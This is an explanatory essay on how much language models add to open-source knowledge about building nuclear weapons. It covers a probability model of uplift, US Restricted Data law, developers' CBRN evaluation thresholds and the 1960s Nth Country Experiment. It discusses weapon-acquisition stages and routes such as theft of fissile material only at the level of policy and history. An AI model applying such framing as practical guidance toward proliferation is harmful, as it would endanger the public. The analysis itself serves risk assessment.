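# How much language models add to what open sources already reveal about nuclear weapons

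## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A nuclear weapon is an explosive device that gets its energy from reactions in atomic nuclei rather than chemical reactions. Nine states have them. A general account of the science behind the first bombs came out within weeks of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and textbooks, declassified reports and histories have added to it since. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, were trained partly on such text. They can explain it, search for more of it and write programs that do calculations. Specialists disagree about whether this brings anyone closer to building a bomb.

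The relevant measure is *marginal uplift*, the increase in a person's or group's chance of success from using a language model, compared with the best means they would otherwise have. Those other means are the *baseline*, and they include books, the web, ordinary software and hired help. Even an impressive, correct answer to a physics question may provide no marginal uplift, because the person who asked might have found the same answer in a textbook. A dull answer can still provide a lot if it stops somebody from spending a year on a mistake.

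### The stages of a weapon programme

Broadly, a weapon programme has to obtain fissile material, design a device, make and assemble the parts, and find a way to deliver the weapon. *Fissile material* here means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and every nuclear explosive needs it. Highly enriched uranium, one of the two types of fissile material used in weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2025), is made by raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 well above its natural level. Reactors produce plutonium, which a chemical process then has to recover from the used fuel.

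The Arms Control Association, a Washington policy group, divides the later stages further, listing explosive testing and integration with a delivery system as separate steps. It notes that states typically need several test explosions to perfect a warhead, especially a small, light one. According to the Congressional Research Service, U.S. estimates of how long Iran would need to build a nuclear weapon include the time to produce enough weapons-grade uranium and to complete a device suitable for explosive testing, but not the time to carry out the tests or fit a warhead to a delivery system.

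Outsiders can see some of these stages much better than others. Allison and Herzog (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that producing fissile material takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions, while the final work on a weapon can be done in small laboratories. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on material for decades, both to constrain weapons programs and to get warning of them.

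The standard a programme has to reach also varies. A military warhead must work reliably after a missile flight or years in storage. A *crude device*, a simple nuclear explosive of uncertain yield, doesn't have to do either. The distinction matters because general statements about "building a nuclear weapon" are often true of one and doubtful of the other. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, judge that a modern weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that such a group might manage a crude device.

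### Two claims that usually travel together

People who expect little marginal uplift tend to claim both that the physics is already public and that material is the real barrier. Case Lackner and Kara connect the two claims, writing that a non-state group might build a crude device from public information and that access to nuclear material is therefore generally considered the main bottleneck. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, likewise identifies access to high-quality material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the principal bottleneck.

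The two claims need separate evidence. The first concerns texts and what readers can do with them. Its best-known support is the Nth Country Experiment, a 1960s exercise in which a US weapons laboratory had young physicists work from public sources. The second concerns guarded buildings, and it could be true even if no textbooks were publicly available.

Neither claim shows that marginal uplift is small. Public physics may be scattered, contradictory or too hard for the reader, in which case help with understanding it is useful. Obtaining fissile material also depends partly on knowledge. Allison and Herzog suggest that language models may guide decisions about enrichment, reactor modelling and the reprocessing of used fuel, the activities that yield fissile material. The experts Case Lackner and Kara consulted thought models were most likely to help a thief or saboteur choose a target and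 plan an attack.

The Case Lackner and Kara paper and the Forum's update are weaker evidence than two documents ordinarily would be, because both came out of the same series of workshops in 2025, which the Forum funded. The organisers also excluded weapon design from the discussions, reasoning that progress there would require classified information, so the workshops never tested whether knowledge is a bottleneck. The participants' judgement on that question came from earlier work on nuclear terrorism. It may well be right, but the workshops add little evidence for it.

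### What is public and what is secret

*Open literature* here means published, unclassified material relevant to nuclear weapons. It includes university textbooks, journal articles, declassified government reports, histories, memoirs and websites. Information about civilian nuclear facilities is also public, much of it in licence applications, environmental reviews and court records.

Governments themselves released a good part of this material. According to *Security Classification of Information*, leading scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, drew up the first principles for declassification, and the earliest policies needed President Truman's approval. In 1945 even the basic physical properties of the heavy elements were secret, but US officials now presume that the properties of uranium and plutonium under ordinary conditions are unclassified.

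*Restricted Data* (RD), on the other side of the line, is the category of US law that makes most nuclear weapon design information secret, whoever produces it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* lists what officials presume to fall on each side, though they may depart from these presumptions in a particular case.

| Subject | Presumed unclassified | Presumed Restricted Data |
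|---|---|---|
| Science | Basic physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering | Properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where mainly useful for weapons |
| Producing material | General descriptions of the processes and their theory | Details of the critical steps or components |
| Weapons | Generic weapon effects; the fact that safety features are in use | Detailed designs and specifications, including those of retired weapons |
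| Tests and forces | Date, place and yield range of US tests | Specific deployments, yields and capabilities |
| Reactors | Civilian power reactors | Features peculiar to military reactors |

In most rows, the general account is public and the working detail is secret, so "the physics is public" is a fair summary of the second column but not the third.

Which of the public claims about weapons are correct also remains partly secret. Journalists, historians and hobbyists have written a great deal about matters that officials will not discuss, and the US government's usual policy is not to comment on whether they are right, because a denial or a lawsuit can confirm a guess. Silence can also reveal information. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) retells the story of G. N. Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who noticed in 1942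 that the well-known names in American nuclear physics had vanished from the journals. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb.

### Why the secrecy reaches private work

Most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but information about nuclear weapons is secret from the start. The Code of Federal Regulations defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (a legal term that includes plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy, except for data that officials have declassified or removed from the category. The definition is based on subject matter and has no exception for work done alone by someone who never held a security clearance, so lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

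The House Committee on Government Operations traces the category of Restricted Data to the drafting of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill would have let basic science circulate freely and restricted only related technical information. After revelations of Soviet espionage in the United States and Canada, his committee replaced that distinction with a single broad category. Even so, the committee's report described the secrets as "matters of science and engineering that other nations can and will discover". Congress kept the category nearly unchanged when it rewrote the Act in 1954, and the U.S. Code still lists the spread of unclassified science and the control of Restricted Data as purposes of the same programme.

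In a 1979 court case, the government explained why the secrecy rules include private work. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb by the writer Howard Morland. Government lawyers argued that Congress meant such information to be secret from birth, so that nobody could release it before officials had weighed its importance. They also argued that facts from public sources could become dangerous once a writer had drawn them together. They did not claim that Morland had stolen anything or seen classified papers. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in the public realm, and added that Morland had needed expertise to pick out the relevant information and assimilate it. Somebody else published comparable material that September, and the case lapsed.

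That remark about expertise anticipates much of the present dispute. If combining public facts takes skill, a tool that supplies the skill makes those facts more useful to people who lack it. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson argue on these grounds that the law may also apply to the output of AI models.

"Born secret" overstates how automatic the rule is in practice. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, the offence applies to anyone who has the information, lawfully or unlawfully, but it also requires a certain state of mind, such as an intent to injure the United States. The regulations presume that new information within the definition is classified until the Department of Energy reviews it, and the reviewing official may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify work by private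 persons, and must do so in writing and with a public notice. Judge Warren never ruled expressly on the born-secret idea, so his decision left open how far the rule binds a private author when no such notice exists.

### How a language model works, and what it might add

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its developers gather text from the web, books and articles, cut it into pieces about the length of a short word, and train the model to predict each piece from the ones before it. After each prediction, a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right piece more probable next time. Over trillions of these steps, the parameters come to encode grammar, facts and common patterns of reasoning, because these improve the predictions. The trained model generates text from its parameters, without consulting a stored copy of the training text.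 It can reproduce a much-repeated passage almost word for word, but it may get details wrong or make them up when a fact appeared only once or twice. Further training on examples and ratings teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

Tools let a model draw on more than what it memorised. With a search tool, the software around the model runs a query and adds the resulting pages to the model's input, so a text its developers left out of the training data can still affect the answer. With code execution, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the output is added to the model's input. The model then doesn't have to do arithmetic by predicting the next digit, although the program may still be wrong.

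People who think models add something beyond the open literature have four kinds of help in mind. One is combining sources. Case Lackner and Kara report that this worried their experts most, since the public record on nuclear facilities is too large and too technical for most people to use unaided. Some of the same experts objected that software could sift large bodies of data long before the latest models, which is an objection about the baseline against which models are compared. A model might also correct errors. A beginner often cannot tell which of two conflicting accounts is wrong. A model may be able to, though it also makes mistakes and states them as fluently as its correct answers.

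A language model can also help with calculation. Allison and Herzog observe that simulation can increasingly do work that once took extensive human effort or full-scale tests, and that many of the programs are open source or on sale. Those programs are part of the baseline, so the model contributes only what it adds to a person's ability to use them well. Finally, a model can guide a particular user by responding to what that person has tried and misunderstood, which a textbook cannot do. Allison and Herzog think that models may walk less experienced staff through technical steps and so replace some of the specialists a programme would have had to recruit. They concede that the expertise of current models is often narrow and less reliable than a human researcher's. They present their mathematical model of the contest between concealment and detection as a way to structure the problem. It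 uses starting values they chose, and it does not measure what any language model contributed to anyone's work.

### Individuals, armed groups and states

The value of this help depends on who receives it. An individual has a low baseline, perhaps a library card and an internet connection, and may learn a great deal from a model, but has almost no prospect of obtaining fissile material. An armed group may have money, recruits and time, but it would still have to steal or buy its material, and could reasonably hope for a crude device at most. A state can build the plants that produce material and employ trained physicists, so its baseline is high. It might still value a model for saving time, or for reducing the number of people and purchases that could give a secret programme away. American classification rules reflect this difference by requiring officials to consider separately whether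 information would help potential adversaries build up a nuclear capability and whether it would help terrorists.

The published arguments are also about different actors. Case Lackner and Kara and the Frontier Model Forum write about thieves and saboteurs who would need somebody else's material. Allison and Herzog write about governments, which may try to make their own without being caught. This difference explains part of their apparent disagreement. Material can be the main obstacle for an armed group, while expertise and secrecy matter more for a state that already has enrichment plants.

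## How to calculate what a language model adds

Making a crude device takes fissile material, an adequate design and a successful build. Let *m* stand for the chance of obtaining the material, *k* for the chance of reaching an adequate design once the material is in hand, and *b* for the chance of building the device once the group has both. The chance that an attempt succeeds is then:

P = m × k × b

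Success here means a device that works. Getting it to a target would need a further factor.

Marginal uplift is the change in P when the attempt uses a language model instead of the baseline. It can be stated as *relative uplift*, the new P divided by the old, or as *absolute uplift*, the new P minus the old. An increase from one in a million to two in a million doubles P but adds only one in a million. Two people can therefore seem to disagree only because one quotes the ratio and the other quotes the difference.

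### What the two claims limit

In these terms, the claim that the physics is public means that k is already near 1. Graham Allison (2009) quotes John Foster, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*. Foster wrote that the open literature contains enough information to make an atomic bomb once the material is at hand. But he was describing what is possible, and seven out of ten groups could still fail at a possible task, which would put k at 0.3.

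If material is the barrier, m is near 0. The political scientist John Mueller argues that it is in a chapter published by the Cato Institute. He says a terrorist group cannot enrich uranium itself, no state is likely to hand any over, and an armed theft would set off an immediate chase.

Suppose that a model raises k to a higher value, k′, and leaves m and b alone. In the ratio of the new chance to the old, m and b cancel:

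P′ / P = k′ / k

Since k′ cannot exceed 1, the ratio cannot exceed 1/k, whatever the value of m. If k is already 0.9, even perfect knowledge raises the chance of success by only about 11 percent. If k is 0.1, perfect knowledge makes success ten times as likely.

In the difference, m and b stay:

P′ − P = m × b × (k′ − k)

Help with design can never add more than m. If m is 0.001, no amount of it can add more than one chance in a thousand.

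Public physics limits the relative gain and scarce material limits the absolute gain, but neither limit implies the other. Even if material is scarce, models may have multiplied a small chance several times over. And although help with design changes the danger little when the physics is public, that danger might still be large.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show the arithmetic. Let m = 0.01, k = 0.3 and b = 0.3.

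| Case | k | P | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3 | 0.0009 | – | – |
| Model doubles k | 0.6 | 0.0018 | 2 | 0.0009 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1 | 0.0030 | 3.33 | 0.0021 |

Whether an extra 0.0009 in the probability of success is negligible depends on how much a successful attack would cost. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, used $4 trillion in a numerical example. At that cost, and assuming that any working device reaches its target, the extra 0.0009 adds $3.6 billion to the expected loss per attempt, so even a small absolute increase can justify substantial spending on prevention.

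The number of attempts also matters. Ten attempts at the baseline figure give 10 × 0.0009 = 0.009 expected successes. If the model doubles k and leads more groups to try, raising the number of attempts to 15, the total is 15 × 0.0018 = 0.027. This threefold increase combines a factor of 2 from better designs and a factor of 1.5 from the extra attempts. The 1/k ceiling applies only to the first factor. Even where k is 0.95 and better designs add almost nothing, more attempts would still raise the total.

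Bunn's own model has the same structure but more detail. He supposed there were two capable terrorist groups, each with a 30 percent chance of making a serious attempt in any year. A group could try four routes (theft by outsiders, theft by insiders, the black market or a gift from a state), and his values for these combine to a 20 percent chance of getting a weapon or material. He then gave the group a 40 percent chance of turning what it got into a working explosive and a 70 percent chance of delivering it. An attempt therefore succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056, so the chance of a successful attack by either group is about 3 percent a year and 29 percent over a decade.

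Bunn's 40 percent covers design and construction together, or k × b in the notation above. Perfect help with both could therefore multiply the chance per attempt by at most 2.5, from 0.056 to 0.14. If the number of attempts stayed the same, the ten-year figure would rise from 29 percent to about 60 percent. This absolute gain is far larger than the one in the invented example, mainly because his 20 percent for acquisition is twenty times the 0.01 used there.

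Bunn offered his values as one plausible set and invited readers to substitute their own. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, think no set deserves much confidence. They note that Bunn's black-market figures rest on the experience of two groups, neither of which obtained any material, and that published estimates of the annual chance of a nuclear terrorist attack run from one in three billion to more than one in two. The upper figure is Graham Allison's, and in his own article it covers a decade, which narrows the range a little. Because nuclear terrorism has no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, Downes and Hobbs would use such models to organise thinking and locate disagreements, not to predict.

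Their objection weakens estimates of absolute uplift more than estimates of relative uplift. All the uncertainty about m carries over into an estimate of absolute uplift, whereas m cancels out of the ratio that gives relative uplift. Researchers still need a value for k to calculate the ratio, but they can at least study how well people understand a technical problem without anyone having to obtain uranium.

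### Where the formula can mislead

The product is correct for any single attempt because k and b are defined as chances *given* success at the earlier stages. It is wrong when an analyst multiplies averages taken across different groups. Groups able to obtain fissile material are probably better organised and better staffed than groups that only talk about obtaining it, so they are more likely to find a good design without help.

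A second invented example shows how much this can matter. Of a hundred groups, ten are capable, with m = 0.1 and k = 0.75. The other ninety have no chance of getting material, so their m is 0, and their k is 0.25. Averaged over all hundred, m is 0.01 and k is 0.3, as before, and b is again 0.3. Multiplying the averages gives 0.0009 and a ceiling of 3.33. The true average chance is 0.00225, since only the ten capable groups count, and perfect knowledge would raise it to 0.003, a ceiling of 1.33. Using the averages understates the starting danger and greatly overstates the possible uplift. A study of how much a model teaches typical beginners could mislead in the same way if typical beginners never get material.

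A long list of required steps is also poor evidence that an attack is unlikely. Mueller listed twenty steps that an atomic terrorist would have to complete and put the odds of success at worse than one in a million. If each step has even odds, the chance of completing all twenty is slightly less than one in a million. Graham Allison replied that some of the steps are unnecessary and that a group would have to finish others before it even tried to acquire material, so their probability is 1 for any group that has reached that point. He is right about the arithmetic. Removing five even-odds steps from the twenty raises the chance of success to about one in 33,000. This does not show that Allison's own estimate is sound.

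A language model may also change m or b. Help with planning a theft of fissile material, which Case Lackner and Kara's experts thought likely, would raise m. The 1/k ceiling would then no longer limit the total. A model that gave modest help at all three stages, making each 1.5 times as likely to succeed, would multiply P by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or nearly 3.4.

In the first invented example, adding 0.01 to k raises P by about 3 percent, whereas adding 0.01 to m doubles it. People who believe that m is tiny because material is scarce therefore have good reason to worry less about tutoring in physics and more about anything that helps a thief even slightly.

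Fixed probabilities also leave out how people respond to one another. Downes and Hobbs cite airport metal detectors, which reduced hijackings but led terrorists towards hostage-taking and assassination. Similarly, a group with a better design might accept a riskier theft, and a government that expected this might tighten its security. Downes and Hobbs add that analysts have to enter a group's choices into such a model, even though those choices are what they most want to learn. The increase from 10 attempts to 15, for example, was an assumption.

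Bunn's work gives some reason to expect such a change. He thinks the yearly chance of an attempt depends heavily on how a group rates its prospects of success, since many groups act when they see an opportunity. When he modelled better security, he assumed the number of attempts would fall by a fifth. A language model that made a group more confident in its design could increase the number of attempts, even if that confidence were unjustified.

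A model that gives its users false confidence can increase attempts without increasing expected successes. Suppose that its convincing mistakes halve k, to 0.15, but encourage users so much that attempts double to 20. Each attempt then has a 0.00045 chance of success, and the expected number of successes is 0.009, the same as without the model. The extra attempts give the police more chances to catch someone, but they could still do harm, because each may involve a raid on a nuclear site or careless handling of stolen material.

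P also doesn't measure how long success takes. If a government would eventually succeed with or without a model, its P is near 1 in both cases, so its uplift by this measure is almost zero even if the model saves it two years.

### Compared with what?

The baseline k has been treated as fixed so far, but the answer depends heavily on what we assume the user would have instead of the new model. Suppose a new model brings k to 0.6, with m and b as in the first invented example. The table compares it with four alternatives, also using invented values. The last is an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published its parameters so that anyone can run and alter it outside the developer's control.

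| Baseline | k without the new model | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 0.2 | 3 | 0.0012 |
| Search engine | 0.3 | 2 | 0.0009 |
| Last year's model | 0.45 | 1.33 | 0.00045 |
| Freely available open-weight model | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.0003 |

Every row has the same new model and the same user, yet one analyst could truthfully report that the model triples the chance of success and another that it adds a fifth.

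The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a baseline that includes the open-weight models already available, because people would still have those if it held the model back. A government asking how much language models as a whole have changed the danger needs a baseline from before language models existed. A comparison with last year's model is poorly suited to either purpose, partly because that model may refuse requests that an altered open-weight model would answer.

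A baseline that is updated each year can also hide a large cumulative change. If each new model raises k by 20 percent over the one before, each increase looks modest, but four of them more than double k. A fixed baseline avoids this problem but becomes less realistic over time. Someone planning a weapon in 2026 can use tools that didn't exist in 2021, so a model might look dangerous against a 2021 baseline even if withholding it would make no difference. The counter-argument is that if every developer justifies its own release by pointing to what others have released, no developer takes responsibility for the combined effect.

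### How developers word the test

*A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs for Assisting CBRN Production* (Stewart, 2024) was an early attempt to ask the counterfactual question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. Stewart asked whether a model has a distinct new role or is "simply repackaging information" that people could find online. He thought that listing the steps and equipment of a production process probably added little to books and the web, and expected more from troubleshooting and writing simulation code. His question is a useful first filter, but it doesn't quite match the formula, because repackaging alone can raise k if the user would otherwise have failed to assemble the information.

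OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses two different baselines for its CBRN tiers. At the first tier, a model gives minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, or minor help to experts. At the second, it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Because public tools improve while the 2021 baseline stays fixed, a new model could fit both descriptions once capable models are public, offering little beyond what anyone can already use but a great deal beyond what anyone had in 2021. OpenAI doesn't use 2021 as the baseline for every threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an overlapping OpenAI policy, quotes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which measures the gain against the company's own researchers as they worked in 2024.

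The same commentary quotes the 2021 wording as the threshold for "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in that area. The wording does not extend to nuclear weapons, for which OpenAI cites both classified expertise and physical obstacles such as access to fissile material. In the formula's terms, OpenAI is claiming that k and m are both low, which is different from saying that the physics is public. A low k leaves room for a large relative uplift, but the absolute gain stays small only because m is low.

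The term "meaningful" doesn't specify how much a model must add. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set a numerical threshold in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. They define material uplift as the relative increase in an adversary's capability over what other public research or tools allow. In their trial, non-experts wrote attack plans with or without an unreleased model, and the comparison group had the internet and a traditional search engine. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had been written with the model. An improvement in a score counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of that score's full range, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan.

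The definition describes a relative increase, but the test requires an absolute increase of a tenth of the scale. A model that raised the rated chance of success from 1 percent to 5 percent would fail, even though it multiplied the chance by five, while a model that raised it from 60 to 70 percent could pass with an increase of only a sixth. The test is therefore least sensitive to relative increases when success is rare without the model, as most people expect it to be for anything nuclear.

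In the trial, two expert panels, one technical and one operational, rated how likely each whole plan was to succeed. For the nuclear plans written with the model, the lower of the two panels' averages was 8 percent. That rating could not have shown material uplift, because even a comparison group at zero would have been only eight points behind. The plans could still have shown material uplift on another score, such as the accuracy of a particular stage, but the trial found none on any score. The same experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level or better in 26 percent of the nuclear plans, but this did not produce a measurable advantage over a search engine.

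The nuclear task was also narrow. Participants played a smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material, move it and get it across a border. They did not have to design or build anything, so the result bears on m but does not test k or b.

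## What people achieved from open sources before language models

Nobody has measured k, the chance that a group with only public sources reaches an adequate design. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, came closest with the Nth Country Experiment, which it ran from 1964 to 1967. The other well-known evidence from before language models is a student's paper, an amateur historian's reconstruction and two expert assessments.

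### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 four states had tested nuclear weapons, and American analysts called the prospect of an unknown number of others doing so the "Nth country problem". Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, writes that the laboratory's managers wanted to know what a single-minded country would need to build a bomb. The experiment's rules, which appear in Frank (1967), *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, set the participants a narrower question, which was whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no contact with classified information. Its yield had to be "militarily significant". The rules gave no figure for this and suggested only that a small number of the weapons should noticeably affect a small nation's foreign relations.

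Three physicists took part. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in May 1964, and Robert Selden joined them in March 1965. All three had received their doctorates in 1964 for work that had little to do with weapons. Dobson had studied radioactive decay, Pipkorn the behaviour of iron under high pressure, and Selden liquid helium. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics. Selden had taken one for a semester, and all he knew about explosives was that one was called TNT. When the laboratory interviewed him, he tried to mention all the nuclear physics he could remember, and he thought it strange that the interviewer didn't seem to mind how little he knew.

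Popular accounts often make the three physicists sound less qualified than they were. The summary of *No Experience Necessary* (Stober, 2003) describes them as "three post-docs with no nuclear knowledge", and the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) calls them students. They were ignorant of weapons, but they were not typical physicists. Government officials later asked W. J. Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the experiment's summary report, whether any three physicists could have done the same. He suggested not, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that obtained the records. The laboratory was selective in hiring, especially of postdoctoral researchers, and Frank placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates.

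The physicists worked inside a weapons laboratory, which had to keep its secrets from them. They received Q clearances, which are required for access to weapon design information, because the law would treat anything they worked out as Restricted Data. But the laboratory showed them no classified documents. They had to send any questions about the substance of the work in writing to a committee of senior staff, through a single go-between, A. J. Hudgins. In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), Frank explains that the committee wanted to rule out "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

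Dobson and Selden kept a record of possible leaks. Once a colleague began telling Dobson what had surprised him most about hydrogen bombs, but Dobson cut him off and left. Another time a secretary rushed around collecting notices for a seminar, and the physicists could tell from this that its subject mattered to the laboratory. Nothing in the released part of the record obviously solved a problem for them, though government reviewers have removed much of the record.

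The committee also stood in for the technical staff a real country would have. The physicists could request a calculation, an experiment or a literature search, but they had to define the problem and its conditions themselves. Some of the experiments were done only on paper. When the staff ran a calculation, they gave the physicists the results but not the program. They also volunteered nothing, and according to Frank, the committee would answer a question correctly without telling the physicists that their approach was wrong.

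These rules protected the experiment but slowed the work. Dobson and Selden spent much of their time wording requests and interpreting the answers. During the first year and a half, they delayed or dropped some questions because they didn't want to look foolish in front of senior staff. Frank thought they also lacked something every weapon designer relies on, which is having to explain and defend ideas to equally talented colleagues with different backgrounds.

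The organisers left out two large problems. They ignored the production of fissile material, and they told the physicists to assume that a workshop could make any material into any shape. The experiment therefore tested only k in the formula m × k × b.

### Would the design have worked?

The experiment ended on 10 April 1967 with a hypothetical test, and the committee gave the physicists a cake inscribed "Welcome to the Club". Nobody tried to build the device, although according to the National Security Archive the report apparently contained enough engineering detail for a machine shop to work from.

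F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two physicists at the laboratory, checked the design with programs that the three designers had not been allowed to use. Frank included their critique in the summary report, but government reviewers have cut most of the critique. In the part that remains, Eby and Germain say that their calculations disagreed with two of the team's numbers and that confidence in the expected yield seemed "unwarranted".

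Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, used those fragments to argue for scepticism about the experiment in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. He pointed out that nothing in the released text showed that anyone except the designers expected the device to work as planned. The closest thing to a favourable assessment was Dobson's recollection, decades later, that Frank had told him and Selden their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein found that too vague to be much use. He guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most, and concluded that people should stop citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design.

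The records released in January 2025 weaken this case but don't refute it. The main addition is the 1969 report on the briefings that Dobson and Selden gave to officials after the experiment. In his introduction to the briefing, Frank told the audience that the team had used only unclassified sources and had succeeded, and that both facts were unclassified. A State Department notice for one of these briefings also describes the result as a "workable nuclear weapons design". Wellerstein had only Dobson's memory as evidence of success, but there is now a written statement from the laboratory that checked the design, made soon after the event.

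Frank's statement includes neither a yield nor a definition of success. It is also compatible with the critique, since a device can work even if its designers had poor grounds for predicting how well. Doubt about performance would matter less to a group willing to settle for a crude device, but Wellerstein notes that such a group would probably not have chosen such an ambitious design.

Most of the 1969 report is still secret. The reviewers removed the answer to one of its listed questions, whether the physicists had found any document particularly misleading. In Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Just Declassified Cold War-Era Docs About DIY Nukes*, Wellerstein said he would most like to know whether the team had followed a different path from the original designers at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory. The answer would help show how far the open literature steers readers towards one approach.

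### What a single success can show

Even if we accept that the team succeeded, one success only supports John Foster's claim that an adequate design is possible. It can't show how often a team would reach one. The laboratory ran the experiment once, with one team, and didn't compare it with a team that was less qualified. A trial of language models would need such a comparison, even if it borrowed the rule about written requests.

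The experiment is most informative about small states, because a government can find three able physicists, give them computers and technical staff, and wait a few years. A government could also give its physicists some advantages that the experiment did not. Dobson and Selden thought that submitting a finished design was harder than preparing one for a test in which they would take part, because they could have learned from the construction and made changes. A real programme would also let its scientists talk to one another.

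The experiment shows little about what novices could do, because all the participants had doctorates and the support of an institution. When asked about terrorists after the attacks of September 2001, Selden said that a group could do it if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources, which is true of very few groups.

### Later attempts and expert assessments

In May 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a physics undergraduate at Princeton, handed in a paper on how a terrorist group might design a crude bomb. According to Lange's *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, the paper came out of a seminar on arms control taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson, and Phillips got an A. Newspapers then made him famous, and people at Princeton argued for months about whether the bomb would work.

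Dyson is the only competent reader known to have assessed the design, and he didn't say that it would work. He later wrote that the sketch was too rough for the question to have any meaning. He was alarmed by Phillips's description of how he had gathered his information, because a twenty-year-old had collected so much so quickly. Phillips got some of it by telephoning companies, so he didn't rely on reading alone. The paper is good evidence that a bright student could find the relevant facts in 1976, but it is weak evidence about k. People often cite it together with the Livermore result as if the two had been checked in the same way.

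John Coster-Mullen had less formal training than Phillips and spent far longer on his research. A truck driver and former photographer from Wisconsin with no physics degree, he reconstructed the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki from declassified papers, photographs, museum exhibits and conversations with veterans. He published the results himself and revised them for many years. Historians of the Manhattan Project, including Robert Norris, praised his work. No weapons laboratory is known to have published a comparison with the original drawings, but that would be expected whether he was right or wrong. His task was also easier than a weapon designer's, because he was describing devices that had already worked and did not have to predict what an untried one would do.

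Two groups of experts considered the broader question without offering a design. The first worked for the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which wrote *Nuclear proliferation and safeguards* (1977) at the request of a Senate committee. The report's chapter *The Non-State Adversary* concludes that some "clever and competent" non-state groups could possibly design and construct a crude nuclear explosive with a significant yield. The assessment assumed that such a group already had the fissile material and a fraction of a million dollars. The group would also need someone who could search and understand the technical literature in several fields, and a versatile technician. A language model might do part of the first person's job, but it is much less useful as a substitute for the technician.

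An advisory panel of 16 people from industry, government and universities helped with the assessment, so informed people read it. But outsiders had no published design to check, and the word "possibly" barely constrains k.

The second group, Carson Mark, Theodore Taylor, Eugene Eyster, William Maraman and Jacob Wechsler, had experience of the American weapons programme, and Mark had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In "Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?" (1987), they judged that people who had never worked on nuclear weapons could build a crude device if they met a number of demanding conditions. The team would need at least three or four specialists, and perhaps more. They also distinguished between schematic drawings, which anyone could find, and the detailed drawings needed to make parts, which were not public and would take people versed in several fields a great many hours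 to prepare.

These authors were competent to check a design, but they published a judgement that rested partly on secret experience outsiders cannot examine. Nobody is known to have tested that judgement by experiment. It is also not wholly independent of the Phillips story, because Taylor had been warning since the early 1970s that terrorists could make a bomb from stolen material, and Phillips wrote his paper to prove him right.

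### The time and training that open sources demanded

Livermore provides the only careful record of how long the work took. Frank gives the total as three person-years, which matches the participants' breakdown. Over the first year and a half, Dobson spent a quarter of his time on the project and Pipkorn half, and Selden worked full time for the last six months, for a total of about 1.6 person-years. In 1966 Selden continued full time and Dobson gave half his time, which adds 1.5.

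According to Dobson and colleagues, almost half of this effort went into the final report and other documentation, which would leave little more than a year and a half of one person's work for designing the weapon. That probably understates the design work, because the physicists found that writing the report improved their understanding. However, they had chosen the harder of two known approaches, partly because they found it more appealing, and they believed they could have submitted a design of the simpler kind much sooner. Eby and Germain remarked that a real government might have put a quick result ahead of an interesting problem.

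Finding the basic facts was the easy part. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) quotes Selden describing going to the library, looking under one subject after another and stumbling across things. The physicists thought a study published in 1960 had already reached their own first level of understanding. They had a complete early design by December 1965 and expected to finish in another month or two, but they needed most of 1966 because they learned from calculations they had taken for a final check how much they had not understood. They wrote that they would have submitted a design based on their earlier understanding if they had known how long this would take. They later considered that a major part of the problem had been "to come up with the right questions".

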